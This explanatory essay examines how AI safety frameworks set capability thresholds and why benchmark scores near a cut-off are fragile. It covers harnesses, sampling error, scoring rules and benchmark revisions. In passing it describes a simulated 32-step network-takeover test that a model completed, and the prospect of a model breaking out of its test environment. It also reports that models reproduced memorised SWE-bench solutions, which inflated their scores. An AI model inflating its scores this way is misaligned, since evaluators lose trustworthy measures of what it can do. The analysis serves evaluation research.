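Professional examiners have a routine for setting a pass mark, the step that AI companies find hardest. The psychologist William Angoff described it in 1971, and many licensing bodies use some version of it. Judges who know the profession picture a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, then estimate the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The average of their estimates is the pass mark.

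Suppose three judges rate five tasks:

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Each judge's pass mark | 69% | 57% | 54% | 60% |

The pass mark is 60%, or three tasks out of five. Judge A is stricter than the others. In a typical exercise, the judges would now discuss the tasks they disagree on most, perhaps look at how real candidates performed, and rate all the tasks again.

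The method addresses one of Glass's complaints, that examiners demand 70% or 90% without asking how hard the questions are. If someone replaces task 5 with a task as easy as task 1, the pass mark rises to 72%. It doesn't address his deeper complaint, because the judges still have to decide what "just good enough" means, and different judges would set a different pass mark. But it leaves a record, so a critic can see that the pass mark depends heavily on Judge A, or that everyone misjudged task 4.

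### Where OpenAI's passing scores come from

OpenAI publishes passing scores, which it calls indicative thresholds, for its biology tests. Four of these thresholds relate to the High level. Astra often refuses to answer the kinds of questions in these tests, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Source of the passing score | Passing score | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as right |
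|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, a decision that the test scores inform but don't determine. It counts three passes out of four, one of which depends on the refusals, and suspects that models have saturated the last two tests. Without those two, Astra passes one test and fails the other. If each test measured a skill that an attacker needs, the failure on ProtocolQA would be enough to rule out the ability. OpenAI reasonably doesn't draw that conclusion, because the four tests overlap and Astra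 does well on most of them.

The 80th percentile is a norm-referenced pass mark, which OpenAI sets from experts' scores, much as California once set one from the score of its median graduating senior. On TroubleshootingBench, the mark is roughly the score of the third-best of 12 people.

The 31% pass mark looks too high for ruling the ability out, because the threshold concerns meaningful help to a beginner. The average expert scored 22.1% on the virology test, so a model that scored 25% would be a better troubleshooter than the average virologist and still fall short of the pass mark. A beginner with an average virologist on call would surely have meaningful help.

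OpenAI comes nearer to Angoff's method in its tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns help to experts with novel threats. Three of the four current tests have passing scores that OpenAI based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts:

| What the model predicts | Passing score | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 or more | 0.40 |
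| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 or more | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all three thresholds and the threshold on a fourth test, and OpenAI concluded that it was not at the Critical level. OpenAI admits that setting these thresholds is difficult and calls them preliminary. It doesn't report whether the experts pictured a borderline model or rated tasks one by one, or how much their answers differed. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent either, since it doesn't specify which tests are decisive.

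AI companies can't simply copy the examiners, because people who judge nurses have met many who were barely competent, while nobody has seen a model that is barely able to replace a weapons specialist. Models also have uneven skills, so a borderline model might solve the hardest task and fail the easiest one, which makes estimates of its performance unreliable. Even so, a company could ask its experts for separate estimates, publish the range, and say in advance what it would do if a model scored within it.

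### How often frameworks use numbers

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most harm a company is prepared to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. The thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

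SaferAI favours having a company set its risk tolerance first and derive the capability threshold from it. For example, if a company accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model leads to an attack of a given size, and expects 50 groups a year to try, each group's chance of succeeding because of the model must stay below 1 in 50,000. Testers can then estimate how much help would push a group past that level, so that the threshold isn't chosen arbitrarily.

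A company arguably sets a tolerance whenever it releases a model, and writing it down lets other people argue with it, even though nobody knows how many groups will try or can measure a chance of 1 in 50,000. A false number might still be worse than an accurate description in words. SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and they predate Anthropic's current policy. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect an immature science.

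Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is numerical and can be met in either of two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If compute and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This second test is quantified, but it compares progress with its own past rate and doesn't describe a particular task.

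### Measures anchored in human performance

Some measures compare models with people instead of with each other. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success to how long the tasks took them.

Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take people eight hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It would then complete 67% of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its horizon is eight hours at 50% reliability and two hours at 80%. Which horizon matters depends on the use. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept 50% reliability, but an employer probably wouldn't.

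A model's time horizon doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model, and most people understand "a day's work for a skilled programmer" more easily than a score of 150 on a composite index. But the horizon depends on which programmers METR times. If they had worked half as fast, every horizon would double. It also depends on scoring choices, and METR has reported three different results for a single model. The UK's AISI applied the same idea to competition mathematics when it tested Astra without any written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result.

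AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, is closer to a pass-fail test, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

Whether this result counts as a pass depends on whether the threshold is meant to establish that the ability exists or to measure danger. One complete attack would have been enough to show the ability, but the danger depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If attempts are independent, a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, and the 10% rate that Kimi K3 later achieved gives 41%. More attempts on the simulated network would not show whether real companies' networks resemble it.

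Definitions of artificial general intelligence often use human percentiles. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale on which a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. These are ranks among people, though they sound like fixed levels of ability. Ranks among people are steadier than ranks among models because the 90th-percentile chemist doesn't improve noticeably from one year to the next.

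Thresholds defined by comparison with human work could still drift if people come to do that work with AI. Anthropic guards against this in its CB-2 threshold, which depends on whether a team would need a leading specialist without the model. A footnote sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Otherwise, each new model would raise what an ordinary team could do without the next one, and the threshold could keep rising indefinitely.

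A model's percentile among humans also has no fixed relation to the harm it could do. Playing chess at the 99th percentile doesn't make a model dangerous, but a beginner might do harm with one that performs at only the 40th percentile of virologists.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A company can set a fixed threshold but still let its response depend on what other companies do. OpenAI added a clause allowing this to its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

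In 2026 Anthropic made a broader change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the demanding set unilaterally, but it has made some further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

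Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk. If one careful developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. That is a real problem, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much. But the argument fits some dangers better than others. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a second such model adds little to what an attacker can do, whereas a second model that breaks out of its test environment is another source of accidents.

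Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they worry that this could weaken standards across the industry. This could happen even if every company acts in good faith. Suppose one developer releases a model over a threshold with slightly weaker safeguards than it had planned, because it believes a second developer is about to do the same. The second developer, which had not decided, now has a precedent and relaxes its own safeguards. Both companies have applied their frameworks correctly, and a third can cite both releases to justify relaxing its safeguards too.

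## How test conditions and sampling error move a score across a line

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test with one harness and 99.9% on the same test with another. If the threshold for a frontier model had been 80%, Astra would have qualified only with the second harness.

Testers choose the harness (the software around the model), how long the model may reason, which tools it can use, how many attempts it gets, how much it may spend, and how to mark its answers. A score describes how the model performs under those choices. Even if testers keep them the same, chance can move a score by a few points, which can be enough to put a model near a cut-off on the other side.

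### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore to work out the goal and the rules. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $ thousand, Standard harness | Cost in $ thousand, Provider Adapter |
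|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the Standard harness, Astra clears a 50% cut-off at only the three highest of the six effort settings. With the Provider Adapter, it clears 95% at every setting.

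The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps the notes it has chosen to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. For Astra, these features condense long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction, and preserve its private reasoning between requests, so it could build on what it had already worked out about a game. The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less. They were about 3.7 times as fast, and they used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

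Budget is another test condition. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had stopped the runs at the cap, Astra would presumably have left some games unfinished.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for what it calls an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which is a large improvement. OpenAI's launch post put Sol's 7.8% in the same table row as a 99.9% score for Astra, with a footnote explaining that Astra had used a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how those two scores spread without the footnote, including in the site's own earlier coverage.

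### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and announced an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" had a commercial context, since the Financial Times had presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock-market listing.

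ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it had already said that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Unlike most of the real world, the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

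With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence for the narrower claim that Astra, with those settings, learns small unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, but much weaker evidence about learning a profession.

### Full marks or part marks

Testers can also change a score by marking the same work differently. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. One requires a model to file an expense claim by following a written guide, finding receipts in several places and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. The marking software checks an average of 27 points per task.

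*RSIAgent* (2026) describes two ways to combine task scores, each of which is between 0 and 1. Partial credit is the average of the scores, and full completion is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. Suppose Ash finishes two of four tasks and scores 0 on the others, while Birch does 90% of each task. Ash scores 50% under both rules, but Birch scores 90% for partial credit and 0% for full completion.

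The real results show a milder version of this:

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% |

When both models can take several actions per step, Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by five points on full completion but trails it by half a point on partial credit. No model would meet a 50% cut-off on full completion. Opus 4.8 would meet it on partial credit, but only if the testers let the model take several actions per step.

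A model's score can also depend on how many steps it is allowed. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from one of the benchmark's partners, gives results at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completes 13% of tasks at all three limits. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completes 4.6%, 13.0% and 13.9%, so it is far behind GPT-5.5 at 150 steps and slightly ahead at 500.

Readers can easily mix up the two scoring rules. In its launch post, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a partial-credit score on the 82 tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI charts full completion. Full completion is the better measure for somebody who wants software to file expense claims unattended, because an almost finished claim still needs a person. Partial credit is better for following progress while most tasks end in failure, since full completion gives the same zero to a model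 that does nothing and one that misses only the last check.

The number of attempts can have just as large an effect. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports three runs of the model Seed 2.1 Pro on 244 tasks from the original, easier OSWorld. The model scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5%, an average of 70.4%. It scored 79.5% when a task counted as solved if any of the three runs solved it. With a cut-off of 75%, the model would fail on each run but pass when all three attempts were combined in this way. With a cut-off of 70%, it would pass on the first two runs and fail on the third, although nothing changed between runs.

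### A score of 42% and a cut-off of 40%

Suppose a test has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does, and a cut-off of 40%. A model scores 42%. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of a proportion p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.42 × 0.58/198) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. This is the typical distance between a score on one test of this size and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 35% to 49%, with the cut-off well inside it. A model whose true rate is 42% would fall below 40% on roughly three such tests in ten.

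The model's whole interval would be above the line if it scored about 47%, or if it scored 42% on a test with about 2,340 questions. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Someone interested only in these 198 questions could ignore sampling error, but a cut-off is normally meant to measure a skill that other questions would have tested equally well.

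The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. If the 198 questions were about 66 passages, three to a passage, and the model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 66 independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error would be 6.1 points. Miller found an even larger effect in DROP, a real reading test, where accounting for groups tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which typical testing software reported standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

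### What repeated runs reduce

Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the variation from the choice of questions.

Miller separates the two. If a model answers each question K times, the squared standard error of its average score is

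(variation between questions + variation between answers / K) / n

In his example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. The variation between questions is then 1/12 and the variation between answers is 1/6. On a test of 198 questions this gives:

| Answers per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points |
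| 10 | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 2.1 points |

The second answer alone provides more than 40% of the possible improvement. Even with unlimited repetition, a score of 42% would have an interval of about four points either way, which includes the 40% line.

Turning down the model's randomness doesn't remove sampling error. A question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions and leaves the standard error at 3.6 points, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

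Repetition doesn't correct a faulty set-up either. DeepSeek-R1, which ran out of tokens in the EU study, would probably have scored badly every time. Repetition also doesn't help if testers report only the best run. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort setting. Suppose a model is equally good at all six settings and takes the 198-question test once at each. In Miller's example, its scores would vary by about 2.9 points from run to run, and the best of the six would be about 3.7 points too high on average. That could lift a 38% model above a 40% threshold.

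ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so one pair of figures in the Astra table is hard to interpret. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning effort. The small amount of reasoning may have lowered the score, or one of the runs may have been unusual. The difference between the harnesses is not in doubt, because it is large at all six settings.

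### Two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, questions that happen to be easy or hard move both scores in the same direction, and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison makes use of this by comparing the models' results on each question.

In the toy benchmark of 200 software faults, Ash repaired 164 and Birch 156. Their separate 95% intervals are 77% to 87% and 72% to 84%, which overlap a good deal. But the totals don't show how often the two models disagreed. Here are two ways to get the same scores:

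| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models repaired it | 154 | 134 |
| Only Ash repaired it | 10 | 30 |
| Only Birch repaired it | 2 | 22 |
| Neither repaired it | 34 | 14 |
| Ash's lead | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.6 to 7.4 | −3.1 to 11.1 |

To find the standard error of the lead, we score each of the 200 faults 1 if only Ash repaired it, −1 if only Birch did and 0 otherwise. We then divide the variance of these scores by 200 and take the square root. A lead of eight faults is good evidence that Ash is better if the models disagree on only 12 faults and split them 10 to 2, but it could easily be luck if they disagree on 52 and split them 30 to 22.

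Even without pairing, two scores can have overlapping intervals when the difference between them is real. In Miller's example, two hypothetical models score 65.5% and 63.0% on a test with 5,000 questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap slightly, between 64.1% and 64.4%. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 point, and the lead of 2.5 points is two and a half times that. Checking for overlap is too strict because it in effect assumes that both scores are off by a large amount in opposite directions at once.

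Even a paired comparison can miss small differences between models when the test is short. Miller calculates that with 198 questions and one answer per question, two models must differ by 13.2 points for a paired test to detect the difference 80% of the time. With ten answers per question, they must differ by 7.5 points. Many gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard are smaller than that.

Pairing suits a rule that compares new models with a reference model. A regulator could keep the reference model's answer to every question and compare each new model's answers with those, which would be fairer to a borderline model than comparing two totals. Pairing can't help with a fixed cut-off of 40%, because there is no second set of answers to compare.

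### What a declaration should report

Anyone who announces that a model has passed a line should give readers enough detail to check it:

- The exact model and its reasoning effort. According to The Next Web, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on one security test from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result from a level of reasoning that its customers can't buy.
- The version of the benchmark, and which tasks the testers left out.
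- The harness, including tools, memory and any limit on steps, tokens or money.
- The number of attempts per task and how the testers combined them. On OSWorld 2.0, Google published the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic published an average of five for Claude Opus 5, according to the tracking site Steel.dev.
- The scoring rule and who or what did the marking. Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 result for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a run in which the company had modified both the tasks and the grading.
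- The number of questions, the standard error and any grouping of questions. For a comparison, readers also need the paired difference.
- The cut-off, when the company chose it, and what it does if the interval includes it.
- Any later change to a published figure, with the reason.

Companies leave out even basic details about their tests. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of false statements. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a standard error for Astra's 4.2% result.

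A leaderboard can also omit a test condition. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with several actions per step, once at 44.3% full completion and once at 31.4%. The labels are identical, so readers can't tell what produced the 13-point difference.

ARC Prize discloses more about its tests than most. It names the harness, effort and cost of each Astra run, publishes its testing code and model settings, and lets readers replay the games. But it gives no standard error, and outsiders can't rerun the main test because ARC Prize keeps that test's games private to stop developers from training on them.

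### When equal conditions are unfair

Strict rules about test conditions can understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, argued that ARC Prize's official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

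OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. On this view, a common harness gives every model the same setup but favors those that happen to work well from short notes.

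ARC Prize used a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who had built software for the test. The Decoder reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-built harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. That is a good argument against harnesses with built-in game strategies, but a weak one against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategies and which any developer can switch on. Astra's 99.9% also came from the private games.

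Which score to use depends on the decision. For ranking models, a common harness is the better default, because otherwise each company chooses its own test conditions. A buyer should look at the model's score in the set-up they will use. A safety team needs the highest score anyone can reasonably obtain, because an attacker can switch on the same settings. If the team tested only with the Standard harness, it might conclude that a model lacked an ability that ordinary customers could bring out.

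Letting each company use its best harness doesn't fully solve under-elicitation, because some models get more attention than others. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Nvidia, which doesn't make Opus 5, later built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level, according to The Next Web. A model from a small developer may never get that kind of help. Testers can reduce the disadvantage by giving every model the same tuning time and budget, and by reporting the common-harness score next to the tuned one.

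## How changing tasks break rankings and cut-offs

A score can also change because the tasks have changed, while the model and the test conditions stay the same. Four kinds of change are common:

| Change | Effect on a ranking | Effect on a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark saturates | The order of the leading models becomes largely chance | Nearly every leading model passes |
| Its owner corrects errors | Most models keep their places, but close ones may swap | Models near the line may cross it |
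| A harder benchmark replaces it | Nobody can rank the models until they take the new test | The old number means nothing on the new test |
| An index changes its tests or weights | Models with different strengths may swap | A whole group of models may cross at once |

### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues based their count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 on an index of how tightly the top five models cluster. They calculate it in four steps:

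1. Take the best score and the fifth-best score.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them, using the square root of the number of tasks in place of the number itself.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get R.
4. The index is e^(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

In the toy benchmark of 200 software faults, the best model scored 82% and the fifth 45%. The standard error is 16.7 points, R is 2.2 and the index is 0.007, so there is almost no saturation. If the best model scored 95% and the fifth 92% two years later, the standard error would fall to 9.3 points and R to 0.32, and the index would rise to 0.90. The index would also be 0.90 if the two scores were 8% and 5%, which the researchers call stagnation.

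The second step strongly affects the result. The 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, and the researchers took the square root to stop the largest from dominating. With the ordinary standard error, the scores of 95% and 92% would give an index of 0.23, which counts as low. When the researchers applied the ordinary formula to their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The figure of 29 out of 60 counts benchmarks above a cut-off, so it is as sensitive as other such counts.

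Age and size predicted saturation best. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula gives larger tests a lower index for the same scores. For example, scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.90 with 200 tasks and 0.48 with 10,000. Larger tests measure small gaps more precisely, but the finding doesn't show that the leading models' scores stay further apart on them. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and asking for open answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference.

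Saturation damages rankings more than cut-offs. The models at 95% and 92% differ by six faults out of 200, so their order could easily change on another 200 faults, but both would still clear an 80% cut-off.

### Correcting FrontierMath

Correcting errors in a benchmark can move a model above a cut-off it had narrowly missed. Birch repaired 156 of the 200 faults, or 78%, and missed the 80% cut-off. Suppose auditors find that the tests for 12 of the faults reject working repairs, and remove those faults from the benchmark. If Birch had failed all 12, its score is now 156 out of 188, or 83%, and it passes.

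FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The problems typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
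| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, after human review, was higher. In an earlier analysis of how much of the benchmark was within reach of then-current models, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% as a precaution.

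According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. This usually happens when errors in the answer key had lowered every good model's score by the same amount. But a fixed cut-off, such as 40%, still became easier to reach on the day of the update.

Some comparisons between the two versions are still possible:

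- A percentage on version 1 can't be set against a percentage on version 2. The tasks differ, and each of the 41 private Tier 4 problems is now worth 2.4 points, up from 2.1 when there were 48.
- Two models' results on the 31 Tier 4 problems that Epoch left alone can be compared, if the results for each problem are available and the test conditions match. With so few problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about nine points.
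- If only the answer key or the marking software was wrong, testers can mark the old answers again.
- If the question itself was wrong, the model has to answer the new one.

Epoch had already used both of the last two methods in January 2026, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For the first problem, it re-marked stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. For the second, it corrected the question and retested only the models that had scored over 10% on the tier, two of which got it right. Leaving out the weaker models saved money and is very unlikely to have changed the top of the ranking, but it might have affected which models passed a 10% cut-off.

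The test conditions had changed too. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold because more and more models were reaching it, but reran only some recent, strong models. So even the scores listed under "version 1" are not all comparable.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified, then its successor

Some benchmarks have too many faults to be worth repairing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from public projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from an older one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

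OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company took the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for, and another 5.1% had other faults.

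The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%. If those 82 problems were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and no model could have reached a cut-off of 85% through programming skill alone.

A model could still pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning used a detail from the project's release notes that was missing from the question. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Higher scores near the top of this benchmark therefore partly reflected having seen the tasks before.

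OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), while human engineers marked 249 (34.1%).

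If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so the 80.3% score shows that "broken" covers faults in both directions. Some tests reject good repairs, but others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. This second fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives another reason: Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

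A company that wrote "at least 60% on SWE-bench Verified" into a contract in 2025 would have had to switch to a new benchmark in early 2026, and then switch again. No formula converts 60% on SWE-bench Verified into an equivalent score on its first replacement, because the two benchmarks have different tasks. The same model could score near the top of one scale and in the middle of the other.

### A cut-off of 55 on the Intelligence Index

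Revising an index can shift its scores even when its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index repeatedly during 2026. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January. By early June, the best models were scoring above 60 again, and Artificial Analysis then made another revision.

| Model | Version 4.0, 7 June | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1, June to August | Version 4.3, September |
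|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | – |

The June figures for version 4.0 come from MEO Advisors, a site that copies the leaderboard, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis.

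Suppose a law calls a model "frontier" if it scores at least 55 on the index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. In September, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3 of the index. No model would have qualified as frontier on that version, because the highest score was 53, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, a supplier whose contract promised a model scoring at least 55 would have gone from compliance to breach without changing the product.

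When a benchmark averages several tests, a saturated test adds many points to every good model's total, and a hard one adds few. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, which it considered saturated. GPQA Diamond had carried 6% of the weight, so a model that scored 90% on it got 5.4 points. The additions included GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, with a weight of 10%. Astra had the best score on it, 33.2%, which earned 3.3 of a possible 10 points.

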